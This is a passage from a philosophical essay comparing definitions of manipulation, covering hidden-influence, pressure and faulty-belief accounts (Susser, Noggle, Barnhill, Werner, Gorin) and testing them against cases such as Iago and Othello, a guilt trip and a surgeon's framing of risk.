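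In a longer article, *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (2019), the three philosophers explain that their test is awareness of the influence, not rationality. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, her friends parade martinis in front of her because they don't want to feel like drunks themselves, and she gives in. In the other, different friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides to stay sober. On their test, only the second group manipulates her, even though she would agree that they led her to the better decision. By the same reasoning, the friend who warns a woman not to sign a lease isn't manipulating her, because she speaks openly. The friend might have been manipulating her if she had left the demolition notice where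 the woman would find it and said nothing.

Michael Klenk rejects the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, but in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) he gives a good argument for it. Suppose the target sees exactly what the influencer is doing. If she goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Manipulation therefore seems to be a separate category only when the influence is hidden, because a person can then act willingly without understanding what moved her.

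Susser and colleagues use a similar argument for the obvious guilt trip. They argue that if the father cannot resist the guilt, his daughter has coerced him, and if he can resist it but doesn't, he has been swayed by bad reasons. They treat one of Moti Gorin's cases the same way. An employee wants a colleague, who is a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he gets the promotion they are both seeking. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and doesn't hide his purpose. Klenk thinks this is clearly manipulative, and most people would probably agree.

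Both halves of the argument are too quick. The employee makes no threat and removes no option, so few theories of coercion would count him as coercing his colleague, even if she cannot resist the drink. And manipulation may simply be getting someone to act for bad reasons. Susser and colleagues also suggest that people who seem to manipulate openly are usually trying and failing to hide what they are doing. That may be true of the daughter if she sighs in the next room, but a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone isn't trying to hide it.

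It is also unclear exactly what must be hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because people can rely on ordinary assumptions, and smokers know roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. If it turned out that alcohol companies had bribed officials to use the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking, the influence would count as hidden. By the same reasoning, the interview suit is not a hidden influence, since interviewers know that candidates dress up and why, even if they don't notice how much the suit sways them.

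But it makes the definition depend on what people have come to expect. Jongepier and Klenk wonder whether internet users can still be unaware of what autoplay and news feeds are doing to them. If everybody expects companies to exploit their weaknesses, an app that does so upsets no reliable assumption. In much the same way, when the baseline was a prediction, the slave owner's habit of daily beatings turned his threat into an offer. Elsewhere in the article, Susser and colleagues write that people "ought to be able to assume" that nobody is secretly staging their lives. That "ought" would stop companies from benefiting from their reputation for exploiting people, but it requires deciding what people are entitled to expect before judging whether an influence is hidden.

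The word "vulnerabilities" creates a similar problem. Susser and colleagues say nutrition labels aren't manipulative, because the labels are open and help correct people's biases. They think putting healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias. But a mental shortcut is a bias only by comparison with some better way of deciding. Leaving vulnerabilities out would make the definition more factual but much too wide, since it would then cover a doctor who keeps her voice calm so that a patient won't panic.

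Sunstein calls influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage the target's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that how much is sufficient is a question about values. If it is right to trick a kidnapper, they argue, then the trick engaged his reflection as much as it should have, and on Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation. Sunstein could answer that he means sufficient for a deliberate choice, not sufficient to justify the influence. Susser and colleagues would need a similar answer for the word "vulnerabilities" in their own definition.

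### Hidden intentions

A target can know that someone is trying to influence him without knowing what she wants. Some philosophers therefore require only that the influencer hide her intentions. In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, Bělohrad (2019) holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend while planning to ruin him. Bělohrad counts even a failed attempt as manipulation, just as a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Susser and colleagues disagree. They hold that an influencer who fails to hide her influence has only tried to manipulate.

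Bělohrad considers the worry that a suspicious person can read an ulterior motive into anything, and answers that only the influencer's actual intention counts and that proving it is no harder than proving that somebody lied. This seems right, because intentions are facts even when they are hard to establish.

Open seduction is a harder case for Bělohrad. In an example of Joel Rudinow's, a wife tries to keep her husband at home by arousing him, and freely admits it. Bělohrad points out that she is certain he won't be able to resist, so she sees no need to hide what she is doing. That explains why she admits it, but her husband may still feel that she has manipulated him.

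Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, calls his approach "non-moralized". On his definition, A manipulates B if A intentionally tries to make B want, intend or do something other than what A takes B to want or intend, using methods that obscure A's intentions and allow A to deny them. His cases include a lobby group's advertising printed to look like a utility bill, an undercover operation to bait an opponent into corruption, and a voter who misstates her preferences on a ranked ballot to get a better result. He expects readers to disagree about which of these are legitimate, but thinks they can still recognise them as the same kind of thing.

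Deniability helps with some guilt trips. If the daughter only sighs, she can later say she was tired, even though her father knows better. The surgeon can say she was just reporting a figure. Other tactics are not deniable. In Anne Barnhill's example, which Klenk discusses, a father keeps telling his daughter Janice that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York, until she cancels the trip. Teenagers who press a friend to smoke are equally open about what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that such tactics work, or count as manipulation, only when the people using them can deny it.

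People also hide their intentions for innocent reasons. Friends who lure someone to a restaurant for a surprise party conceal their purpose and have a cover story ready. Whitfield could accept that this is manipulation, because he does not claim that manipulation is always wrong. Bělohrad would find this harder to accept, since he thinks the deception involved makes manipulation prima facie immoral, meaning wrong unless something defeats the presumption.

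### Bypassed deliberation

Suppose an advertiser flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice, and people buy Coke without considering whether they want it. Subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like this, but if it did, nearly everyone would call it manipulation. The example suggests that manipulation is influence that produces behaviour without involving the target's deliberation.

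According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Cave draws a related distinction between a person's concerns, which are the things she consciously favours, and motives that move her unconsciously. He uses the term "motive manipulation" for influence that works on the unconscious motives, or that uses near-hypnotic techniques or crude conditioning. He does not say that all manipulation is motive manipulation.

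Defining all manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning makes it a factual matter. A psychologist could in principle test whether a message changed what people did without entering their deliberation. But none of the five test cases fits this definition. Othello thinks about little except what Iago has told him. The father knows that he feels guilty and weighs that guilt against wanting the car. Even the surgeon's patient thinks about whether to have the operation, although she may not notice that the wording has made it more attractive.

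### Feelings and pressure

Othello's jealousy and the father's guilt suggest that manipulation works through feelings. On an affective definition, manipulating someone means intentionally changing her feelings so that an option seems pleasant or unpleasant, making her more or less likely to choose it while leaving her at least some freedom to decide otherwise. Tom Sawyer does this when he gets other boys to whitewash a fence by acting as if the work were a treat. Manipulation in this sense can be open or secret, and its motive can be selfish or kind.

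This definition covers guilt trips but leaves out tricks that don't depend on feelings. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who gets a partner to clean the house by lying that their mother is coming to visit. The partner may feel little about the visit and just draw a sensible conclusion from a false belief.

The affective definition also has trouble with the friend who knows about the demolition, because her news makes the flat less appealing too. A defender would say that the friend gives a reason and the feeling follows from it, whereas a manipulator aims at the feeling directly. This distinction is factual but hard to apply, because most effective appeals supply information and feeling together. Janice's father, for example, tells her something that may well be true about how he will feel.

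Other philosophers look at how hard it is to refuse. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants a good relationship with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation in this middle ground between persuasion and coercion. Joel Feinberg similarly describes a "spectrum of force" for ways of getting people to act, running from compulsion to simple requests. Coercion lies towards the forceful end, and manipulation lies between coercion and persuasion.

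Pressure accounts for nagging and peer pressure, and for guilt trips whether or not the target sees through them. It does not account for Iago, who mostly feigns reluctance. Most writers in this group accept that, because they regard pressure as only one way of manipulating people.

People could agree on the cut-off that a scale of difficulty needs, but deciding who is responsible for the pressure is harder. If the doctor would have been upset anyway, and says so, he may only be informing the patient of a consequence. If he makes a show of displeasure to get his way, he is imposing a penalty. We can tell these cases apart only by comparing his behaviour with how he would otherwise have behaved, or with how a doctor should behave, so defining pressure requires a baseline, as defining coercion did.

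Michael Kligman and Charles Culver try to describe the mechanism more closely. They write that an influencer becomes manipulative when he stops trying in good faith to convince the target and instead puts pressure on what he presumes to be the "manipulable features" of her motivation. The description fits many cases, but a reader can't tell which features are manipulable without already knowing what manipulation is.

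Rudinow's 1978 proposal does better. He noticed that pressure alone is not enough, and required the influencer to aim it at a weakness he thinks will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore covers attempts to influence someone by "deception or by playing upon a supposed weakness". It includes Iago because he deceives, and the employee with the drinks because he plays on an addiction. The weakness need not be real, as long as the influencer believes it is.

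If "weakness" means whatever the target can't resist, then a man who can't bear to break a promise has a weakness, and anyone who knows this and reminds him of his promise is trying to manipulate him. The definition gives a more sensible answer if keeping promises counts as a strength, but that requires judging which motives a person is better off without.

The five test cases come out as follows.

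| Test case | Hidden influence | Hidden intention | Bypassed deliberation | Changed feelings | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago and Othello | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The obvious guilt trip | No, at most a failed attempt | No, unless the daughter can deny it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The surgeon | Yes, if the patient misses the effect of the wording | Yes, if the surgeon poses as neutral | No | Perhaps, if the figure works by calming fear | No |
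| Dressing up for an interview | No, because interviewers expect it | No | No | Yes, if it works by making them like him | No |
| The friend with a fact | No | No | No | No, if the feeling only follows from the reason | No |

### Too narrow or too wide

The strict bypassing definition fails because guilt trips and nagging give people something to deliberate about. The obvious remedy is a looser definition, on which manipulation can let the target deliberate but adds something non-rational to the process. Joseph Raz suggests something like this when he writes that manipulation "perverts" the way a person reaches decisions. "Perverts" implies a value judgement, but one could replace it with "adds a non-rational influence to". The looser definition covers the father's guilt, Othello's jealousy and the patient's reaction to the survival figure.

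It also covers wearing a suit to an interview, and showing a smoker a picture of diseased lungs that makes him quit although he already knew every fact it conveys. A parent who asks a child how she would feel if somebody took her toys is relying at least partly on feeling. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard to believe that all moral persuasion of this sort is manipulative.

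These examples suggest that the mistake was to treat feelings as non-rational. Fear can be a reasonable response to the risk of cancer, and Jongepier and Klenk note that philosophers have long regarded negative emotions towards injustice as rational. A revised definition could count appeals to fitting emotions as rational persuasion, and only appeals to unfitting ones as manipulation. The lung picture would then not be manipulation, but Iago's conduct still would be, because his victim has nothing to be jealous about.

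The definition now needs a standard of fit. The facts seem to be enough in Othello's case, because Desdemona has been faithful. The father's case is harder, because he and his daughter may agree about what the car costs, what she was hoping for and what he has already spent on her, and still disagree about whether he should feel guilty. Bělohrad doubts that many situations have an objectively appropriate emotional response. He argues that emotions reflect values as well as information, so two people who know the same facts may find different emotions appropriate.

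A defender could try to replace fit with a factual test of whether the influence would have worked just as well if the facts had been different. The daughter's sighs would make her father feel guilty whether or not he had neglected her, whereas news of a demolition would lose its force if the friend could not back it up. The test is promising, and an experimenter could run it, but someone would still have to decide which facts are relevant, because every influence is insensitive to some facts. The lung picture would frighten a smoker just as much if the packet were a different colour, and nobody minds, because the colour has no bearing on whether to smoke.

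Combining the definitions doesn't avoid the problem. If manipulation is either hidden influence or pressure, Iago and the daughter both manipulate, and the friend does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an "or" doesn't explain why the two belong together. That is a reasonable objection to a theory of manipulation, but a definition made of two factual conditions is still factual. However, joining conditions with "or" can only add cases. The combined definition includes the guilt trip, but it still wrongly counts the calm doctor and the surprise party as manipulation. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation has elements of both coercion and deception narrows the class instead, but it excludes cases of pure peer pressure, in which nobody tries to mislead the target.

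### Accepting a wide and neutral class

Some defenders of value-free definitions accept the loose version even though it includes harmless cases. On their view, the candidate in the suit and the government that prints the lung pictures are both manipulating people, and whether either act is wrong is a separate question. Shlomo Cohen takes a similar position in the book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, although he denies that manipulation has sharp boundaries. He counts calming somebody's insecurities by non-rational means, so that a conversation goes smoothly, as manipulation. He thinks people consider manipulation bad because its most extreme examples are bad, although much of the rest helps them get along.

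This gives Allen Wood the neutral word he wants. Two people who disagree about the surgeon can agree that she chose the survival figure to sway her patient, and then argue about whether she should have. It also leaves questions about harm open. Susser and colleagues think manipulation threatens people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that manipulated people can remain fully autonomous, and that researchers must test whether manipulative technology reduces its users' autonomy. The two sides can only have this dispute if loss of autonomy is not part of the definition.

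If the class of manipulation is wide, knowing that an influence belongs to it is little help in deciding whom to complain about. A regulator cannot ban every influence that works partly through feeling, and a wife who accuses her husband of manipulating her means something other than that he cheered her up. The proposal to call both pharmacists coercive had the same drawback. As the encyclopedia entry observes, the problem has moved, because people will now want to know what separates wrongful manipulation from the rest.

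The wide class also leaves one boundary in dispute. It is supposed to exclude rational persuasion, but if the father really has neglected his daughter, her reproach may simply give him a reason. We can avoid judging whether it does by including every influence that works through feeling, whether or not the feeling is fitting, but then the entire original disagreement about the daughter is still unsettled. If someone asks why her tactic is objectionable and the lung picture is not, the natural answer is that the smoker has good reason to be afraid and the father has no good reason to feel guilty.

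## Definitions by faulty beliefs, feelings and reasons

One family of definitions is based on the difference between the smoker and the father. On these views, manipulating someone means leading her away from what she ought to believe, feel or want, or getting her to act on bad reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them trickery accounts because they model manipulation on deception. Just as a liar tricks people into a faulty belief, other manipulators trick them into faulty feelings, desires or reasons.

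### Noggle's levers

Noggle compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers inside a person, and the ideals in his 1996 definition to the levers' proper settings. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its proper setting. Nobody's levers are ideally set, so strictly speaking the manipulator tries to move a lever further from its proper setting than it already is.

Lies violate the ideal of truth. Red herrings violate the ideal of attending to what is relevant, and so does overwhelming someone with accurate but useless information. A charity also violates this ideal by not mentioning how much of each donation goes on salaries.

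Temptation makes a person want something more than she thinks she has reason to, and conditioning can do the same. According to a story Noggle repeats, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. He had acquired a desire without any reason for it. Dunstan's thesis *Manipulation and Influence* (2023), which defends Noggle's approach, describes a prisoner whom guards beat whenever he speaks his native language. After his release, he still avoids it when no guard can hear him.

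An emotion can be wrong in kind as well as in strength. For example, Mary has to cancel a picnic, which is a reason for Peter to be sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, makes Peter angry with her instead. Emotions also direct attention, and they should direct it to what matters at the moment. Suppose Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds her, truthfully, that her employer may soon lay people off. Her anxiety fits the news but is irrelevant to the holiday decision, and Jack wants her to feel it only because it makes her easier to bully.

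Under this definition, whether influence is manipulative therefore depends on its direction, not its method. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves is using emotion but not manipulating. A therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement isn't manipulating either. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill compares two fathers who use similar methods. Janice's father makes her cancel a trip by talking about his fears. The other father, whose daughter has embezzled money, spends a weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should give it back. Both daughters feel guilty and do as their fathers wish, but only Janice's father is trying to produce more guilt than he thinks is due.

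This solves a problem with the definitions by mechanism, which counted either too many appeals to feeling as manipulation or too few. It also classifies some cases differently. In the martini example, some friends openly parade drinks in front of someone trying to stay sober, so Susser and colleagues do not call it manipulation. Noggle's definition counts it as a clear case of manipulation by temptation, provided the friends know she thinks she shouldn't drink. Others secretly post articles about calories, which is not manipulation on Noggle's definition if they think the calories are a good reason to abstain.

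### Bad reasons, self-interest and deliberation

Claudia Mills proposed a similar definition in 1995. As the encyclopedia quotes her, a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. This describes political speeches well, but not a tempter, who may offer no reason at all. Barnhill adds the example of a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell makes buyers more inclined to make an offer. The homeowner doesn't present the smell as an argument. A bakery that puts its cookies by an open window uses the same smell to attract passers-by, but there the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie.

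Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. She imagines two ways of getting President George W. Bush to approve torture and invade Iraq. In one, Vice President Dick Cheney flatters Bush's image of himself as a man who makes tough decisions. In the other, the political adviser Karl Rove tells him that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected. If Rove knows that re-election is a terrible reason to invade a country, he is leading Bush away from the ideals, just as Cheney is. But Barnhill thinks only Cheney manipulates Bush, and Rove merely gives him advice.

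Barnhill's explanation is that Rove appeals to Bush's self-interest. She can't define manipulation as making people act against their interests, because a nurse who flirts with a stubborn heart patient until he takes his medicine manipulates him for his own good. She therefore asks whether lapses of that kind typically serve the person who makes them. Letting a flirtatious nurse decide one's treatment typically doesn't, even if it does this time. Barnhill then needs an exception for unusual circumstances. If Rove is secretly working for the other side, and stirs up a rivalry in Bush that usually serves Bush well but will now put voters off, Rove does manipulate him.

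Barnhill's 2014 definition therefore requires that the target fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in the target's self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present context. This clause depends on an intuition about Rove that not everyone will share. It also adds another disputed standard, because people disagree about what is in someone's interest at least as much as they disagree about which feelings are fitting. A separate clause in the draft excludes lying and intimidation, and Barnhill concedes that it looks ad hoc.

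Jason Hanna (2015) looks at deliberation as a whole. He suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational influence that actually makes the target's deliberation worse, whether or not the influencer thinks it does. Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) reports that Hanna also denies that manipulation implies guilt, so someone can manipulate in good faith.

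Massimo Renzo (2025) says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons for action, in order to make her fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The second possibility covers the case of the nurse, whose patient has every reason to take his medicine but takes it to please her. Renzo thinks manipulation uses a person's rational powers rather than bypassing them, just as a red herring works only on somebody who is looking for clues.

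The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "reasons" can mean many things, including reasons a person recognizes, reasons she has never noticed, moral reasons and prudent ones. A con man who talks a thief out of his loot interferes with the thief's response to his selfish reasons, but may bring him closer to doing what he has moral reason to do. We can't tell whether the con man has manipulated the thief until we know which reasons count.

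### Whose standards?

Every definition in this family needs a standard for what counts as faulty, which could be the influencer's, the target's or the correct one. Noggle grants that we have no procedure for working out which facts are relevant to a decision, or whether a slight calls for anger or just annoyance.

Suppose Ruth believes in hell. Her friend Daniel has stopped going to church, and over several evenings she describes the fires of hell to him until he can't sleep and starts going again. A neighbour who hears about this thinks hell doesn't exist.

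If Ruth's standards are the ones that count, she has not manipulated Daniel. She thinks that hell is real, that nothing could be more relevant to his decision, and that terror is the right response to hell. The neighbour can report all this without believing any of it. If Ruth had lost her faith years ago and only wanted Daniel back in the choir, the same conversations would be manipulation, even if hell exists.

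The neighbour does have to ask Ruth how she thinks people should come to faith, and not just whether she believes in hell. Ruth may think people should come to God out of love and that faith based on fear is worthless. She would then be leading Daniel astray by her own standards, even though she believes everything she tells him. Werner points out that an influencer's ideals have to include views about how a person should come to have a feeling, as well as which feelings the person should have.

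If Daniel's standards count, the neighbour must find out what they are. Ruth has manipulated Daniel if he thinks nobody should accept a belief out of fright, but has helped him if he thinks he had been suppressing a fear he ought to feel. His standards are also psychological facts, so the neighbour can again avoid taking a side in the argument about hell. But Daniel's standards may change during the conversations. If he starts as a sceptic and ends up grateful, Ruth has changed the standards that determine whether she manipulated him, unless we use the ones he held on the first evening.

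Judging whether a feeling is faulty by the target's own standards has a worse problem, which Werner mentions. Some people are irrationally guilt-ridden or submissive. A woman who thinks she ought to feel guilty whenever anyone is displeased with her is easy to manipulate, yet the guilt that a manipulator makes her feel is not faulty by her own standards.

If the correct standards count, the neighbour has to judge for himself whether Daniel's new belief and fear are faulty. He thinks Ruth has given Daniel a false belief and a groundless terror, so on this answer she has manipulated him, however honest she was. A neighbour who believes in hell will say that she warned him. The two neighbours may agree about everything Ruth and Daniel did, thought and felt. Their disagreement is partly about a question of fact, whether hell exists, though nobody can check the answer. But they may also disagree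 about how afraid an uncertain person should be, and settling whether hell exists would not settle that. Whether such standards are value judgements is itself disputed. Werner also finds it odd that, on this answer, Ruth could manipulate Daniel by moving him towards a view that both of them, after careful reflection, sincerely think right.

Two of the three answers let an observer apply the definition without endorsing any standard. Noggle chooses the influencer's standards, partly because she is the one person sure to know them. He also draws a parallel with lying, where whether someone is lying depends on whether she believes what she says, not on whether it is true. If we judged deceptive manipulation by the truth instead, a person could manipulate by asserting what she took to be true and relevant.

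In one of Noggle's examples, two people are competing for the affection of a third. One of them, a chemist, bores the third person by thinking about his work at dinner. His rival mentions a new finding in his field, knowing that it will start him thinking about work. He may be grateful for the information, but she is manipulating him, because she thinks it is irrelevant to the business at hand.

The drawback of this view is that sincere influence never counts as manipulation. A racist who stirs up fears he thinks warranted is not manipulating anyone, and nor is a child who sulks because he believes his wishes matter more than other people's. The philosopher Gillian Brock raised with Noggle the case of an advertiser who believes in his own non-rational advertising. Noggle replies that this man doesn't manipulate, just as a sincere flat-earther doesn't lie, and doubts that there are many such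 advertisers. He stresses that people who aren't manipulating are not thereby excused. A sincere racist may be worse than a cynic who only pretends to be one, since he actually holds those beliefs.

### Werner's objections

Werner thinks Noggle's definition has an unacceptable consequence. He imagines a school principal who despises the group one of his students belongs to. The principal talks down to her to make her afraid of his own group, and he thinks this fear is ideal for her because it keeps her in her place. The principal may even want to stop her thinking clearly, since he thinks she ought to obey without thinking. On Noggle's definition he is not manipulating her, because he is moving her towards the condition he thinks she should be in.

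Egon, a man who values only the satisfaction of his own desires, is an extreme case of this. He is convinced that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal when they serve him, so he can flatter and deceive all day without ever leading anyone away from what he considers ideal. Few people are like Egon, but Werner sees him as having an ordinary bias to an unusual degree. The more self-centred someone's view of other people is, the less often their behaviour will count as manipulation under the definition, although we normally expect self-centred people to manipulate more.

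Noggle's definition also wrongly counts some decent behaviour as manipulation. Egon occasionally gives in to sympathy and treats someone honestly. The principal, out of professional habit, sometimes teaches the student well. Each then believes he is making the other person worse than she should be, so the definition classes his honesty or good teaching as manipulation.

A defender of Noggle can answer part of this with a distinction Werner draws. People can disagree about the general standards, such as whether beliefs should be true, or about how to apply them in a particular case. Werner thinks Noggle was probably worried about the second kind of disagreement. If so, the definition can fix the general standards for everyone and leave only their application to the influencer. When Egon lies, he is knowingly trying to produce a false belief, which falls short of the standard of truth even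 though he thinks a false belief would suit him better. The definition also doesn't count the principal's good lessons as manipulation, at least as far as they give the student beliefs that the principal thinks are true and relevant.

This reply doesn't help much with feelings. The principal can accept the general standard that fear should fit its object, and he thinks the student's fear does fit, so he will still count as sincere.

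Werner's other main objection concerns someone who wants to avoid manipulating people. Under Noggle's definition, she must go by her own ideals *for the other person*. If she asks what she would think fitting in his position while keeping her own character and commitments, she may learn little about what is fitting for him. If she imagines having all his values as well, she is in effect using his ideals instead of her own. There are many positions in between, and Werner argues that the definition cannot specify one without a claim about what is really ideal for him.

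Werner thinks observers have a related problem. The principal's opinions about what is good for the student look more like opinions about his own privileges. Werner compares them to a biography of David Hume that matches nothing in Hume's life and a good deal in Aretha Franklin's. At some point we stop accepting that the book is about Hume. If we have to judge whether an opinion is at least plausible before we can say whom it concerns, an observer can't report what the influencer believes without making that judgement.

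That conclusion seems too strong. A biographer can be wrong about nearly everything and still be writing about Hume, if Hume is the person he was trying to find out about. Similarly, we could ask whether the principal would change his mind if he learned more about the student, or only if his own position changed. This is a hard question about his psychology, but it doesn't require an opinion about how students should feel. The objection about guidance is harder to answer, because someone deciding what to do cannot settle how far to adopt another person's values by describing her own.

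Noggle's definition is still useful only for judging individual intentions, and it works best for beliefs. It is little use to anyone else who needs to know whether manipulation took place. Kate Manne, whom Werner cites, observes that Noggle rejected the target's standards because influencers might not know them, and then adopted standards that targets might not know. In 2018 Noggle proposed using the influencer's standards to decide whether a particular person was guilty of acting manipulatively, while objective ones might serve for public policy, such as whether doctors should use nudges. Werner replies that this would separate the ethical use of the word from the political one. Regulators would also have to decide which fears are reasonable, as the neighbour did.

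Werner also denies that either the target's standards or the correct ones are a complete answer on their own. He finds a mixture more promising and gives Barnhill's definition as an example, since it can combine the influencer's ideals with the target's actual interests. A mixture matches more of our judgements, but it loses the neutrality that made Noggle's answer attractive, because somebody has to decide what the target's interests are.

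### Pressure as induced weakness of will

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are difficult cases for all of these definitions. A child who asks for an ice cream forty times isn't tricking anyone, and his parents may have no false beliefs or unsuitable feelings when they give in. Dunstan classes pressure as a simpler kind of influence and reserves the term "true" manipulation for the other cases.

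Noggle has since tried to include pressure in the definition of manipulation. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) discusses the theory of that name, which he defended in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. Tricks induce a faulty mental state. Pressure induces an akratic choice, in which a person acts from weakness of will against her own judgement of what would be best, as when parents buy their child an ice cream because they are worn down, though they still think the child shouldn't have it.

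This part of the theory is unusually neutral. Whether the parents acted against their own judgement depends on what they thought, which an observer can find out without making a value judgement about ice cream. If this test worked for all pressure, it would give a factual account of the cases that definitions based on trickery leave out.

The encyclopedia leaves open whether it does work, and refers to doubts that Cohen raised in 2025. One reason for doubt is that giving in is often sensible. The parents may decide that twenty minutes of peace is worth the price of an ice cream, and they may be right. The patient who takes a drug so as not to upset his doctor wants a good relationship with her, and that is some reason to take it. Dunstan describes someone handing out flyers who keeps pestering a passer-by until taking one is the easiest way to get past. The passer-by makes no mistake in taking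 the flyer, because the pestering has made that the best option.

Noggle could say that people who yield sensibly have not been manipulated psychologically. In 1996 he similarly set aside the case of the clinic's admitting officer, because the officer's options had changed but his judgement had not. But then the same nagging counts as manipulation of a weak parent and not of a shrewd one, unless the child's intention decides the matter. A five-year-old has probably not considered which kind of parent he has, so it is hard to see how his intention could decide it.

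Weakness of will may also be too broad a test for manipulation. In one of Barnhill's cases, two strangers grab the same coat at a sale, and one says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other doesn't believe she is in any danger and has no good reason to give up the coat, but she loses her nerve and lets go. Her choice looks weak-willed, but Barnhill would call the threat intimidation, which she distinguishes from manipulation.

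### The five test cases

Leaving pressure aside, the verdicts depend on the choice of standards as follows.

| Test case | Influencer's standards | Target's standards | Correct standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iago and Othello | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The obvious guilt trip | Yes, if the daughter thinks the guilt excessive | Yes, if the father thinks it excessive | Depends on what he owes her |
| The surgeon | Yes, if she thinks the wording leaves the patient too calm | Yes, if the patient would think so | Depends on how much a 10% risk of death should weigh |
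| Dressing up for an interview | Yes, if the candidate thinks clothes should not count | Yes, if the interviewers think so | Depends on whether clothes bear on the job |
| The friend with a fact | No | No | No |

The first and last cases rely only on standards that hardly anyone disputes. People should not believe that a faithful wife is unfaithful, and someone about to sign a lease should know about a demolition.

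To classify the guilt trip, at least in the last column, we need a view about what fathers owe their daughters. The surgeon's case is less obvious. Nearly everyone agrees that a decision about an operation should not depend on which of two equivalent figures the patient hears, but that standard counts against both figures, and the surgeon has to choose one. On Noggle's definition, she manipulates only if she tries to leave the patient further from the ideal than he would otherwise be. To say whether "90% survive" makes him too calm or "10% die" makes him too frightened, we need to know how frightened he should be, and sensible people disagree about that.

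The verdict on the candidate depends on a milder dispute, since a suit is some evidence about a salesman and very little about a programmer. But under the definition in the first column, a candidate who privately thinks clothes are irrelevant, and wears the suit because he knows they sway interviewers, is acting manipulatively, while a vainer candidate who wears the same suit believing that clothes matter is not. Noggle can accept this, since he thinks insincerity makes the difference, but most people would want to excuse both candidates.

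Noggle's definition also depends on the wrong thing in the case of James, who argues his devout cousin Jacques out of his faith in the hope of an inheritance. If James finds the arguments sound, he is giving Jacques what he takes to be a true and relevant belief, so the definition counts him as manipulative only if he also thinks Jacques's resulting despair is unwarranted. But if James considered a godless life not worth living, he would think the despair warranted, and his conduct would look no less manipulative, because he would still be using the arguments to get his cousin's money.

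## Definitions by the influencer's aim or lack of care

Whatever James thinks about despair, he chose his arguments because he expected them to get him the money. If a forged letter had been more likely to work, he would presumably have forged one. Some philosophers think this attitude is what makes influence manipulative. On their view, even a sound argument can be manipulative, depending on why the influencer chose it. Her reason for choosing it is a fact about her mind, so people with different values should be able to agree on it.

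### Good reasons used as levers

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues against the common view that manipulators always bypass or subvert their targets' ability to reason. The claim about bypassing is easy to reject, since manipulated people such as Othello and the guilty father still think about what to do.

"Subverting" can mean several things. It might mean putting the target in a state of mind in which they can't think well, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. But some manipulators only exploit a weakness that is already there. In Gorin's example, a 90-year-old woman insists on a treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. The doctor tells her the death rate instead of the survival rate, and she "refuses" the treatment.

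Perhaps, then, subverting someone's reasoning means stopping it from serving her aims. This fits the old woman, who wants above all to live longer, but it doesn't fit Jacques, who reasons correctly from what he believes. One could reply that reasoning should lead people to what they really have reason to do, and that Jacques was wrong to think that a godless life isn't worth living.

Gorin answers this reply with two more cases. In the first, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends that time giving her sensible advice and sound arguments to win her trust, but then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the second, a candidate called Green cares only about global warming, an issue that won't win her the election. She learns from pollsters which policies are popular, argues well for them and wins. She then cuts emissions, which most of her voters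 oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones. The friend had good reason to trust the man during those months, and the voters had good reason to support Green's platform. Gorin still thinks that the man and Green manipulated them.

Gorin's explanation builds on Claudia Mills's remark that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that a good reason can also work as well as a bad one, so someone who cares only about the effect will use good reasons whenever they are effective.

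Green is the less convincing of the two examples, because she hides the policy she cares about most. The friend also believes something false, since she doesn't know why the man is being so helpful. Definitions based on faulty beliefs or hidden intentions can therefore count both cases as manipulation too. We could separate Gorin's view from these definitions by supposing that Jacques knows his cousin James is after the money and finds his arguments convincing anyway. James would still be trying to talk him into suicide for profit, though some people might no longer call it manipulation.

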